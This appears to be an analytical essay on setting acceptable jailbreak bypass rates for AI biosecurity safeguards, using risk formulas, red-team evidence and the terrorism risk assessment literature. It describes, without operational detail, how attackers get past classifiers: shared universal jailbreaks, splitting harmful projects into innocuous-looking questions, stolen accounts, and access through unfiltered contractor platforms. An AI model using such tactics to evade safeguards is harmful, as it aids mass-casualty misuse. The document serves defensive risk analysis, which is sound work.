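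The disagreement depends largely on whether an attacker has to find a jailbreak once or for every answer. In Clymer and colleagues' model, a universal jailbreak that takes 10 hours to find shifts the whole curve by 10 hours and hardly changes the risk. If each of 50 answers needs a new jailbreak that takes 10 hours to find, the attacker needs 500 extra hours, and a six-month project takes a year.

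Even that may not deter enough people. In Righetti's estimates, the share of attackers who persist roughly halves each time the length of a project doubles. If that pattern continued, the project would have to take 120 times longer to reduce the number of persistent attackers by a factor of 120. People would surely give up sooner, but delay alone is unlikely to bring b down to 1 in 120. The safeguards would have to stop most attackers completely or get them caught.

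Another reply was that an attacker has to send many suspicious requests to find a jailbreak, which makes detection easier. This is plausible, but detection only helps if somebody acts on the warnings. In May 2025 Anthropic planned to use more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreak attempts after they happened, but by February 2026 it had given this less priority because the results were not "actionable enough". It has caught some people, either by other means or since then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the operations the company disrupted up to August.

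Attackers may also be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, and someone who follows bad instructions may lose weeks. Clymer and colleagues considered penalising red-teamers for wrong answers to reflect this, but chose to let them resubmit freely. This makes the test easier than a real attack, so it tends to overstate the risk.

### Red-teamers and real attackers

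Red-teamers have other advantages. Developers hire them for their skill at jailbreaking, while a person who wants to start an epidemic may never have tried it. Red-teamers also do not risk prison, and bounty hunters on Anthropic's programme get free access to the model. If 1% of red-teamers succeed, the success rate for novices working alone could be far lower.

Real attackers can do things that red-teamers cannot, such as using stolen accounts. They may also be more motivated. A bounty hunter who finds nothing after a week can move on to a better-paid problem, while a committed attacker may continue for a year. Clymer and colleagues propose paying red-teamers large sums for success, replacing those who do badly, and excluding anyone with shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer not to delay a release. A bounty also fails to reveal a jailbreak if its finder can sell it for more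 elsewhere, which is partly why Anthropic watches black markets.

Skill at jailbreaking is also different from skill in biology. A biologist may know how to split a dangerous project into questions that look like ordinary research, and Anthropic says sophisticated attackers do disguise their intentions this way. A bounty built around a few plainly dangerous questions does not test this tactic. Anthropic thinks splitting a project this way is unlikely to help an attacker much, because it designed its classifiers to limit the tactic.

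The people whom developers catch misusing their models are an imperfect guide to those they miss. WDBO, an American broadcaster, reports that the misusers Anthropic found ranged from politically motivated individuals to state-sponsored groups. That list omits anyone who avoided detection, and those people matter most for b. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one of the company's goals is for its internal red team to find jailbreaks better than all its bounty hunters combined, which suggests that Anthropic does not yet regard its own staff as a substitute for outside hackers.

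Some attackers would not need a jailbreak. Anthropic turns off its biology classifiers for certain trusted users, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company. In February 2026 it put the number of other exempt users at a few hundred, not counting those on its service for the US government. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger gap, which Anthropic disclosed later. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside firms that vetted them did so inadequately. Anthropic has since raised its rating of what the risk was in February from "very low" to "low".

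A rough calculation suggests how much such a gap could matter. If the 50,000 contractors attempted attacks as often as STEM graduates with AI help do in Righetti's model, they would make 0.003 attempts a year (50,000 × 0.06 per million). At 13,000 added deaths per attempt, that is 39 expected deaths a year. Even if the classifiers stopped everyone else, this would be about 40% of a limit of 100 deaths a year and about four times a limit of 10. The models the contractors used may have been less helpful than the AI Righetti had in mind, in which case the estimate is too high. The estimate would be too low if would-be attackers had sought out the work to get access.

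## When attackers share jailbreaks or respond to the safeguards

The formula M × b × u × D assumes that attackers act independently and that the number of attempts, M, does not depend on the safeguards. Both assumptions can fail if one person posts a universal jailbreak on a forum. Everyone who reads the post can use the jailbreak until the developer fixes the weakness, and more people may try an attack after hearing about it.

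Clymer and colleagues explicitly make the same two assumptions. When they simulate a jailbreak that appears after release, they assume it does not change how many people attempt an attack.

### A jailbreak that everyone can use

Sharing can be added to the formula by splitting b in two. Let q be the chance that a working universal jailbreak is available to the attacker, and b0 the chance that the attacker gets through when there is none. Then

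b = q + (1 − q) × b0

Suppose b0 is 0.1% and a public jailbreak works for two weeks a year. For an attacker who needs the model at a random time, q is 14/365, or 3.8%, and b is 0.038 + 0.962 × 0.001, or about 3.9%. Even a perfect defence against lone attackers would only lower b to 3.8%. With Righetti's published figure of 12,000 preventable deaths, the model would add about 470 deaths a year, compared with 12 if there were no public jailbreak.

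To keep b at 0.8%, the target for a limit of 100 deaths a year, q can be at most (0.008 − 0.001) / 0.999, or 0.7%, which is about two and a half days a year. A developer who fixed every public jailbreak within 24 hours would meet this target if there were no more than two a year.

A test on isolated people would probably miss the problem. If b0 is 0.1%, there is about a 70% chance (0.999^360) that 360 testers would all fail. That result would meet the standard for a target of 1 in 120, even though the real b would be nearly five times that target.

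The main reply is that making a weapon takes months, so a jailbreak that works for two weeks is of limited use. The table shows the effect on someone who works on an attack for six months, if the jailbreak works for one two-week stretch a year.

| What the attacker needs | Chance of getting it from the public jailbreak |
|---|---|
| One session, at any time during the project | 54% |
| One session, at a time the attacker cannot choose | 3.8% |
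| Help throughout the project | 0% |

The 54% is (182 + 14) / 365, the chance that at least part of the two weeks falls within the project. The formula's 4% is therefore too low for an attacker who can wait for a jailbreak and get all the help they need at once, but too high for one who needs help throughout the project.

Clymer and colleagues assume something close to the last row. In their example, experts judge that a novice would gain nothing from answers beyond the first three each day, or 42 in two weeks. An attacker could save those answers for later, but could only ask why an experiment had failed after it happened. If real projects are like this, quick patching brings b well below 4%.

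Fixing jailbreaks does not help much if new ones appear just as fast, because an attacker can then move from one to the next. If public jailbreaks were available as often as Anthropic's upper limit allows, one day in every 5 to 10, the formula would give a b of 10% to 20%, which is at least 12 times the target. Even then, Anthropic's safeguards could meet the target, but only if most attackers need help for a long time.

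### When safeguards fail together

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with backup equipment. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, either of which can cool it, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. But a flood or a maintenance mistake can disable both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If one in ten of each pump's failures has a shared cause, both pumps fail about 1 time in 900 (0.001 + 0.009²), roughly 11 times as often as when failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all of the plant's emergency generators.

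An AI system's layers of safeguards can also share a weakness. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer retrains the model and its classifiers on the same known jailbreaks. This strengthens both layers, but an unfamiliar kind of jailbreak could get past both. Three layers that each stop nine attackers in ten let through 1 attacker in 1,000 if they fail independently, but about 1 in 90 if all three share a tenth of each layer's failures. Engineers reduce this problem by making backups different from each other, for example by putting pumps of different designs in separate rooms. A developer could likewise train classifiers on different data, or add identity checks, which do not depend on what the attacker types.

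A shared jailbreak also makes the safeguards fail for many attackers at once. The next table compares two cases with the same average b of 4%. In one, each attacker independently has a 4% chance of getting through. In the other, a jailbreak that everyone uses works for the whole of one year in 25, and nobody gets through in the other years. Both cases use invented values of 10 attempts a year, an uplift of 0.05 and 10,000 deaths per success.

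| | Independent bypasses | Shared jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Average added deaths a year | 200 | 200 |
| Years with at least one added success | 1 in 50 | 1 in 62 |
| Years with two or more | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 290 |
| Chance of ten years with no bypass | 2% | 66% |

Expected deaths are the same because b is right on average. But bad years are rarer and worse, and years with two or more added successes are about 19 times as common.

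Whether this changes an F-N curve depends on what counts as one event. The curve stays the same if each attack is a separate event, but if a regulator counts all the attacks in a year as one disaster, the frequency of 20,000 or more deaths rises 19-fold. Evans and Verlander found this boundary problem in criterion lines. A mild penalty for large disasters would make little difference here. With the exponent of 1.2 from the 1980 American draft, the shared jailbreak raises the harm score by only 6%, because most attackers who get the help still fail.

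The last row of the table shows a bigger problem. Ten years without a bypass is strong evidence that b is below 4% if bypasses are independent. But if they come from rare shared jailbreaks, a developer with a b of 4% would still have a two-in-three chance of going ten years without one.

### When M depends on b

More people may attempt an attack if success becomes easier. Righetti doubles the estimated rate of attempts by people without biology PhDs when AI can coach them, and news of a jailbreak could have a similar effect. Strong safeguards may deter people, especially if they expect the developer to report them to the police.

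Suppose the limit is 100 added deaths a year, with the same invented uplift and deaths per success. If M is fixed at 10, b(max) is 100 / (10 × 0.05 × 10,000), or 2%. Now suppose that each percentage point of b draws in another 10 attempts a year, so M = 10 + 1,000 × b. Added deaths are then

(10 + 1,000 × b) × b × 500

This reaches 100 when b is 1%, because 20 × 0.01 × 500 = 100. The target is now twice as strict. A developer who ignored the response and aimed for 2% would face 30 attempts a year and add 300 deaths, three times the limit. (This assumes that the newcomers could not succeed without the model.)

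A weaker response would hardly matter. If M rose linearly with b and only doubled once the safeguards were gone completely, b(max) would fall from 2% to 1.96%. The dependence therefore matters only if M is sensitive to small changes in b. That could happen if a few well-publicised bypasses convinced people that the safeguards were weak. Would-be attackers do not know b and have to go by reputation, so a model with good safeguards but a bad reputation could attract more attempts than a model with poor safeguards that nobody talks about.

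### Where blocked attackers go

If one developer blocks people, they may try another developer's model. Suppose model A has a bypass probability of 1%, model B has one of 20%, and both give the same uplift. If everyone who fails with A then tries B, the chance of getting help from at least one is 1 − 0.99 × 0.8, or 20.8%. If A's developer cuts its bypass probability to 0.1%, that chance falls only to 20.1%. Counting only its own model, A's developer would calculate that it had reduced added deaths from 50 a year to 5, but the combined total would fall only from 1,040 to 1,004. If B's developer instead matched A's original 1%, the total would fall to about 100.

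A's safeguards still matter, since without them attackers would not need B. But once one model is much easier to get past than the rest, most of the benefit comes from improving its safeguards.

A blocked attacker who switches to a different kind of weapon may do much less harm. Righetti's inputs imply that AI help adds more than 10,000 expected deaths to the average attempt by a STEM graduate. If a blocked attacker gave up on causing an epidemic and killed ten people some other way, the safeguards would still have prevented nearly all of the expected harm. They would have prevented less if the attacker had switched to another weapon that could kill thousands.

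*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) shows how an attacker's ability to switch plans can change the best defence. In its example, an attacker has two plans, A with a 30% chance of success and B with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. An analyst who expects the attacker to choose B would defend only against B.

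But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work and will switch to A if it wouldn't. Defending only against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the defences saves 0.6 × 800,000 when the attacker uses B, plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 when the attacker switches to A and succeeds, for a total of 576,000. An AI developer that puts all its effort into the most likely route to mass harm could make the same mistake.

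Brown and Cox also argue that better-informed attackers can be less of a threat. If the attacker could check both plans in advance, there would be a 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% chance that neither would work, in which case the attacker would not attack. They call this the lowest-risk case for the defender. An attack is less likely, but the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% if the attacker could not check either plan and tried B. A fall in M can be misleading for the same reason. If safeguards mainly deter people who would have failed anyway, M could halve while expected deaths barely change.

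### The dispute over terrorism risk assessment

Security analysts were debating these assumptions long before language models could help anyone make a weapon. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a computer-based assessment of the risk from 28 biological agents. It divided an attack into steps, from the decision to attack to the casualties, and experts estimated the probabilities. Engineers had developed this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, for reactors. A simpler version multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence. The jailbreak formula has a similar form, with M as the threat, b × u as the added vulnerability and D as the consequence.

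Cox (2008) objects in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that multiplying these factors ignores correlations between them. The same objection applies to a bypass target. Suppose attempts normally occur at a rate of 10 a year, and the rate triples during the two weeks in which a public jailbreak works. The number of attackers who start in those two weeks, and so get through, rises from 0.39 to 1.16 a year, while M rises by only 8%. Multiplying the new M by the old b of 3.9% gives only 0.42. To get 1.16, an analyst has to average b over attempts rather than over days.

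DHS had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review its assessment. In its 2008 review, the council recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had fixed it. It objected mainly that DHS treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like earthquakes. The council wanted the analysis to calculate the probability of each choice from what an intelligent attacker would do after seeing the defences. It proposed models in which the attacker picks whichever option does the most damage.

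*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), a commentary by members of the review committee, uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 to illustrate the problem. It argues that experts would have given low probabilities to both the World Trade Center as the target and planes as the weapon, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is less convincing than it sounds, because any plot is unlikely when described in enough detail. An analyst should add up the risks of all the plots that could kill thousands, and that total might not have looked small.

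DHS rejected much of the criticism. In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that its experts had considered terrorists' aims and decisions when estimating probabilities. It also objected that the council's alternatives assumed terrorists always know which choices will do the most damage, when even the US government could not always predict this. DHS's simpler parallel analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of its priorities. DHS cited a poll of specialists and a literature review by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt as evidence that using probabilities was at worst debatable.

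Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three co-authors then defended the method in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). In the passages that Brown and Cox quote, Ezell et al. call expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They also argue that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, so estimating the chance of an attack is not fundamentally different from estimating the chance of an accident. Brown and Cox reply that attackers act on their own knowledge, which the analyst may not have.

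This argument about attackers' choices is less damaging to b than to M. Skilled red-teamers study the safeguards and change tactics when one fails, so an estimate of b from their results is an output of attackers' choices, roughly as the council wanted. The council recommended red teaming in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of its review, but warned that it only reveals weaknesses and does not directly show how to divide money between defences.

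Red-team results can still mislead if the developer does not know who is behind them. Brown and Cox give an invented example in which a defender sees only the last row of this table:

| | Attack A succeeds | Attack B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

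Attack A appears four times as likely to succeed as attack B, but only because elite attackers nearly always choose it. Elite and non-elite attackers would both do better with B. If the defender improves its defences against A and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. For the same reason, a developer that ranks jailbreak techniques by how often they work could fix the wrong one first. Measuring b over a whole attempt avoids part of this problem, since it doesn't matter which technique the attacker used. But the developer has to measure b again after each fix, because attackers may have changed techniques.

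Two other objections matter less. Brown and Cox point out that publishing a risk ranking can undermine it, because terrorists may avoid the attacks that the defender considers most likely. Knowing that a developer's bypass target is 1 in 120 does not help an attacker get through, although knowing which subjects its classifiers leave uncovered might. Cox also objects that the product is a poor guide to dividing a defence budget. That objection has less force when a developer only wants to know whether one model meets one limit, but it applies again when the developer divides that limit between biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

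The council also advised DHS to drop the estimate of how often terrorists would start an attack, which it called "a distracting embellishment". DHS could drop it because the department mainly wanted to rank biological agents, and a factor that is the same for every agent does not affect the ranking. A developer cannot drop M because the developer has to compare expected deaths with a fixed limit.

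The council's alternatives do not provide an estimate of M either. A model of an intelligent attacker can predict which weapon or AI system that attacker would choose, but not how many such people there are. It also assumes the attacker has already decided to do harm, whereas the developer needs to know how many people will make that decision. The council added that after a first attack, every assumption and value in the DHS model would change. If that is right, an estimate of M may hold only until the first successful attack, after which imitators could raise M and new security measures could lower it.

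Some later reviews take a middle position. In a report on nuclear plant security, the National Academies conclude that expert estimates of terrorism risk can still offer useful insights, though they are subjective and can be very uncertain. Drawing on the literature, Righetti recommends keeping the model simple, including a range of expert opinion and discussing the threat in words as well as numbers. Brown and Cox go further and recommend replacing the single best estimate of what attackers will do with a list of the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. The defender would then choose the defence whose worst result across that list is least bad.

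## What survives when the number of attackers is uncertain

The largest acceptable bypass probability is L / (M × u × D), so an analyst who expects ten times as many attempts has to set a target ten times as strict. Estimates of how often STEM graduates would attempt an attack differ by a factor of 200 depending on the method, and u and D are also uncertain.

Righetti gives a 90% range for the combined result. With AI help and no safeguards, lone attackers would cause between 1,200 and 305,000 expected deaths a year, with a median of 14,000. If we attribute all of these deaths to AI, a limit of 100 a year gives the following targets:

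| | Expected deaths a year with AI help | b(max) for L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low end (5th percentile) | 1,200 | 8%, or 1 in 12 |
| Median | 14,000 | 0.7%, or 1 in 140 |
| High end (95th percentile) | 305,000 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,050 |

Safeguards that let through 1 attacker in 12 would just meet the limit at the low end but allow about 25,000 deaths a year at the high end. The six subject-matter experts who reviewed the study gave an even wider range of 500 to 550,000 deaths, which means the target could be anywhere from 20% to 0.02% of attackers let through.

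### Why percentiles cannot be subtracted

Some of these deaths would happen without AI. Righetti's range for a world without AI help is 146 to 35,000 deaths a year. Subtracting this from the range with AI help, low end from low end and high end from high end, could give the wrong range for the deaths AI adds, because the two low ends may rest on different assumptions. If biologists hardly ever attempt attacks but many novices would with AI help, deaths could be near the low end without AI and near the high end with it.

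An invented example shows how far off the subtraction can be. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities:

| | Deaths a year without AI | With AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility A | 100 | 20,000 | 19,900 |
| Possibility B | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Possibility C | 10,000 | 14,000 | 4,000 |
| Median | 2,000 | 14,000 | 4,000 |
| Mean | 4,033 | 12,333 | 8,300 |

The medians without and with AI are the same as Righetti's, and the difference between them is 12,000, but the median number of added deaths is 4,000. Subtracting the means does give the mean number of added deaths (12,333 − 4,033 = 8,300). To get a proper range for the added deaths, an analyst would draw one value for each input, use those values to calculate deaths both with and without AI, subtract, and repeat many times.

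The baseline makes little difference to the targets above. At the median it is about a seventh of the total, so attributing every death to AI makes the target about 15% too strict. That error is small compared with the 250-fold difference between the two ends of the range.

### Why the target should use the mean

Because L is an average, a target based on a middle value can be far too lenient. Suppose the deaths without safeguards are equally likely to be 1,000 or 100,000 a year. A developer might take the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 10,000, and aim for a bypass probability of 1%. The model would then add either 10 or 1,000 deaths a year, an average of 505, which is five times the limit of 100. The mean number of deaths without safeguards is 50,500, so the right target is 0.2%.

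The same correction applies to Righetti's range. If the uncertainty follows a log-normal distribution, the mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The steps are:

1. On a logarithmic scale, the width of the range is ln(305,000 / 1,200) = 5.54.
2. A 90% range is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so σ = 5.54 / 3.29 = 1.68.
3. The mean is e^(1.68² / 2), or about 4.1, times the median.

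If the median is 14,000 deaths a year, the mean is about 58,000, and using the mean lowers b(max) from 0.7% to 0.17%, or 1 in 580. A developer who used the median to set the target would allow about 410 expected deaths a year, four times the intended number.

The factor of four is rough because the published figures are not exactly log-normal. A log-normal distribution with this range would have a median of about 19,000, not the published 14,000. Fitting only the upper half of the range, from 14,000 to 305,000, gives a mean nearly six times the median, while fitting only the lower half gives a mean three times the median.

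More uncertainty can make the target stricter even if the best guess is lower. The subject-matter experts' median was 7,000 deaths a year, half of Righetti's, but their range was wider. The same steps give a mean of about 67,000, almost ten times their median, so a target based on their mean would be slightly stricter than one based on his.

Averaging the targets instead of the deaths errs in the other direction. Under the same log-normal distribution, the average b(max) is about 2.9%, which would allow some 1,700 deaths a year. The average is this high because the cases in which hardly anyone attempts an attack dominate it.

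The mean is weak because much of it comes from cases that nobody can check. In this distribution, about half of the mean comes from the top 5% of cases and a quarter from the top 1%. Data on past epidemics can't settle how likely such extremes are. Righetti cites one study of epidemics since 1600 that implies an average of 2.2 million deaths a year while an epidemic lasts. A later study lowered the average to 1.5 million after changes that included using only modern data and cutting off epidemics with a billion deaths. The forecasters he surveyed, especially the subject-matter experts, thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical data implied.

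Righetti warned his reviewers that extreme values can greatly raise a distribution's mean. In his example, cutting off the log-normal distribution for deaths in one epidemic at 10 million lowers its mean from 2.7 million to 1.7 million. He advised reviewers to check what their distribution implied about the worst case and to trim it if that seemed absurd.

Discarding the top 5% of the distribution for yearly deaths halves the mean to about 29,000 and raises b(max) to 0.34%, a smaller change than one might expect. Extending the tail could matter more. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the true figure is 50 million deaths a year would add 50,000 to the mean, nearly doubling it. It therefore seems best to use the mean and state where the tail ends, so that critics can dispute the cut-off directly.

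### Which inputs cause the spread

Uncertainty about the number of attempts explains only part of the wide range. Righetti gives a 90% range for each input without AI help, so we can estimate how much each one contributes. If the inputs are independent and roughly log-normal, the squares of their widths on a logarithmic scale add up. An input whose range spans a factor of 100 has a width of ln(100) ≈ 4.6 and a squared width of 21.2. For a factor of 10, the squared width is 5.3, so the first input contributes four times as much to the spread.

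| Input | 90% range for biology PhDs | Factor | Share of the spread, PhDs | Share of the spread, STEM graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 40,000 to 400,000 | 10 | 10% | 3% |
| Chance of making a virus in a laboratory | 5% to 50% | 10 | 10% | 21% |
| Chance of overcoming practical obstacles | 40% to 100% | 2.5 | 2% | 6% |
| Rate of trying, per million a year | 0.03 to 3 | 100 | 38% | 33% |
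| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 4 | 3% | 3% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 100,000 to 10 million | 100 | 38% | 33% |

For PhDs, the squares add up to 55.8. The square root of this is 7.47, so the combined range spans a factor of e^7.47, or about 1,750. M is the number of people times the rate of trying, and together these account for 26.5 of the 55.8, or 48%. If an intelligence agency could tell a developer exactly how many PhDs would attempt an attack each year, the remaining range would still span a factor of about 220. (The range for all attackers together is narrower than the one for PhDs alone, partly because errors in the three groups' estimates can offset each other.)

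Deaths per epidemic contribute as much as the rate of trying, even though Righetti rates the evidence on epidemic deaths as strong and the evidence on the rate of trying as weak. This is because the range for deaths mostly reflects differences between epidemics rather than uncertainty about their average. A limit on expected deaths depends only on that average.

If D is limited to the range of his sources' averages, 0.4 million to 4.5 million, the combined range for PhDs narrows to a factor of about 580. M's share of the uncertainty rises from 48% to 66%, which makes it the main source, but the range would still span a factor of about 40 if M were known exactly.

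Changing one input at a time can hide the combined effect of changing several. When Righetti raised the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus to 10%, the median stayed below 10,000 deaths a year. When the rate at which they attempt an attack was raised to 1 per million instead, the median stayed below 33,000. With both changes, it rose above 100,000. If AI makes attacks easier and this attracts more attackers, an analyst who tests each change separately will underestimate the risk.

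### When the uncertainty changes the decision

A developer needs a precise target only if the safeguards' bypass probability falls inside the range of possible targets, which here is 0.03% to 8%. The next table shows how many deaths a year three levels of safeguards would allow.

| Bypass probability | Low end | Median | High end | Verdict for L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 240 | 2,800 | 61,000 | Fails throughout |
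| 1% | 12 | 140 | 3,050 | Undecided |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1.4 | 31 | Passes throughout |

A developer with a bypass probability of 20% should improve its safeguards, and learning more about terrorists would not change that. Similarly, in the cyber calculation, public access exceeded the limit across a tenfold range of estimates for the cost of cybercrime. If the bypass probability is 0.01%, more research on attackers is also unnecessary, unless the truth lies well outside the 90% range.

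The range alone doesn't settle whether 1% passes, but the mean does for anyone willing to rely on it. 1% of 58,000 is 580 deaths a year, and discarding the top 5% of the distribution still leaves about 290. Someone who doubts that the tail is so heavy could reasonably disagree. The result also depends on L, since with a limit of 10 deaths a year, 1% would fail across the whole range.

The test is easier to apply to bad safeguards than to good ones because developers also have to measure b. If 20 of 100 testers get through, b is almost certainly above 8%, which is enough to show that the safeguards fail. To show that b is below 0.03%, a developer would need about 9,000 attempts with no bypasses. A developer with excellent safeguards may therefore be unable to prove that they pass across the full range of attacker estimates.

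### Break-even analysis

Instead of estimating M, an analyst can ask how large it would have to be for the safeguards to fail:

break-even M = L / (b × u × D)

Security researchers have used this approach for decisions about terrorism. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) asked whether the United States was right to spend an extra $75 billion a year on domestic security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In Slate, they explain break-even analysis as a way to find how many attacks would justify such spending.

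They assumed that the extra money reduced the risk by 45 percentage points. For attacks that each cost $100 million, the spending is worthwhile only if there would otherwise be at least 1,667 successful attacks a year ($75 billion / (0.45 × $100 million)), or more than four a day.

| Loss per attack | Attacks needed to justify the spending |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year |
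| $5 billion | 33 a year |
| $200 billion (11 September 2001) | About 1 a year |
| $5 trillion (a nuclear explosion in a large city) | 1 in 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart concluded the spending was excessive. They deliberately chose assumptions that favoured it, such as leaving out the cost of airport delays, so correcting these would only strengthen the conclusion. They also did not need a good estimate of the number of attacks, because the spending would be justified only if the country faced four a day, and nobody thought it did.

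This was useful because official estimates had been poor. Mueller and Stewart report that after the 2001 attacks, American intelligence estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were at large in the country. By 2005, the FBI and other agencies had found no true sleeper cells.

For AI, Righetti's figures of 12,000 preventable deaths and about 5.2 attempts a year imply that unrestricted help adds about 2,300 deaths per attempt. If b is 2%, each attempt adds 46 expected deaths, and expected deaths reach 100 a year at 2.2 attempts a year. The developer then has to judge whether people make more than about two serious attempts a year worldwide.

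Existing estimates fall on both sides of two attempts a year. Righetti's method based on extremist beliefs gives about 0.1 a year, and the survey answers give more than 20. Break-even analysis does not settle this case, but it does settle more extreme ones. If b is 0.01%, the break-even number is about 430 attempts a year, which hardly anyone would consider plausible. If b is 20%, it is about one attempt every five years.

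The approach also moves much of the uncertainty into the number of deaths per attempt. If we use the mean of 58,000 deaths a year, each attempt adds about 11,000 deaths without safeguards, and the break-even number of attempts at a b of 2% falls from two a year to one every two years. For biology PhDs, whose attempts are much more dangerous, the break-even number is about one every 13 years. The last row of Mueller and Stewart's table has the same problem. When one attack can do enormous damage, a handful per century is enough to justify the spending, and the historical record is too short to rule out that rate.

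A developer that only has to choose between safeguards can do so without knowing how many attackers there are. Stewart and Mueller's *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* compared three measures against a repeat of the 2001 attacks, including air marshals and barriers that protect the cockpit when its door is open. It also examined a mix with 75% less money for air marshals and more for the other two measures. If two safeguards cost the same and face the same attackers, the one that lowers b more is better whatever M is. M matters again when the developer has to decide whether the better safeguard is good enough or worth its cost.

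### Averages, high percentiles and worst cases

People who accept the same range can still choose different targets, depending on how cautious they want to be.

| Basis of the target | Deaths a year without safeguards | b(max) for L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 14,000 | 1 in 140 |
| Mean | 58,000 | 1 in 580 |
| 95th percentile | 305,000 | 1 in 3,050 |

Mueller and Stewart favour averages. Evans and Verlander's proposal for industrial accidents, to minimise expected disutility, also relies on an average. Of the three, only the mean keeps expected deaths at the limit. It is also somewhat cautious, because in a log-normal distribution this wide, the mean is at about the 80th percentile. If a developer meets a target based on the mean, there is about an 80% chance that the true figure is within the limit.

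A high percentile suits people who want to be confident that a limit holds. Bowen wanted about 99% confidence that a reactor met its limit, and the template that Anterola and colleagues propose for biology uses the 90th percentile of simulated results. Unlike the mean, a percentile doesn't depend on how bad the cases beyond it are. This is a practical advantage but also its main drawback, since the 95th percentile is the same whether the worst 5% of cases involve 400,000 deaths a year or 40 million.

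Precautionary rules go further and require planning for the worst plausible case. Brown and Cox come close to this when they advise defenders to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Raman and colleagues are also cautious, setting some thresholds as if safeguards did not exist. Such rules make most sense when nobody can defend a probability distribution, which is arguably true of M.

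Mueller and Stewart argue strongly against worst-case thinking. They quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier, who points out that it can support opposite conclusions: a nuclear plant might melt down, but without the plant there might be a disastrous power shortage. Likewise, releasing an AI model might help someone start an epidemic, but withholding it might delay a vaccine that would have stopped one.

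They also criticise the Department of Homeland Security for often giving possible targets up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences, then adding up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. A site could get a high score even if there was no chance of an attack. A capability threshold that ignores M has a similar flaw.

Caution can also accumulate without anyone intending it. Clymer and colleagues suggest making uncertain assumptions conservative, which is sensible for one or two of them. But suppose an analyst sets every input for biology PhDs at the top of Righetti's range:

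400,000 people × 3 per million × 50% × 100% × 40% × 10 million = 2.4 million deaths a year

Each value is at its own 95th percentile, but the ranges imply only about a 1 in 5,000 chance that the product is this high. A developer who wants a 95% safety margin should apply it once, to the final result.

The mean number of attackers seems the best basis for a limit on expected deaths, with the 95th percentile reported alongside it. If safeguards pass at the mean but fail at the 95th percentile, the developer knows that the result depends on unlikely, high attacker counts and can decide whether more safety is worthwhile.

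### What a laboratory trial can narrow

Experiments can reduce some of this uncertainty. In the Active Site trial, the largest so far, novices with language models did no better on the core laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ratio of novices' success rate with the models to their rate without them was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with the models making novices much less successful or more than doubling their success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

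After seeing the trial's results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that the AI models made success 1.42 times as likely on a typical task (range 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 times as likely on the core sequence of tasks (range 0.69 to 2.35). Participants with the AI models also did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The AI models probably helped a little, but Hong and colleagues found no sign of a large effect.

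This is evidence about u. Righetti's main scenario assumes that AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points. A similar increase in the trial would have meant about 13 successes among the 77 people who had access to the models, instead of 4. The comparison is loose, because most participants were still undergraduates, and the trial lasted eight weeks and tested separate tasks rather than a whole project.

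The trial's effect on the target can be roughly calculated. If models multiply STEM graduates' unaided success rate of 1% by 1.32, the rate rises by 0.32 percentage points. With 0.6 attempts a year and Righetti's other inputs (26% for practical obstacles, a 20% chance of an epidemic and 2.5 million deaths), that adds about 250 deaths a year, so b(max) for L = 100 is 40%. With a factor of 2.35, the top of the range, b(max) is about 10%.

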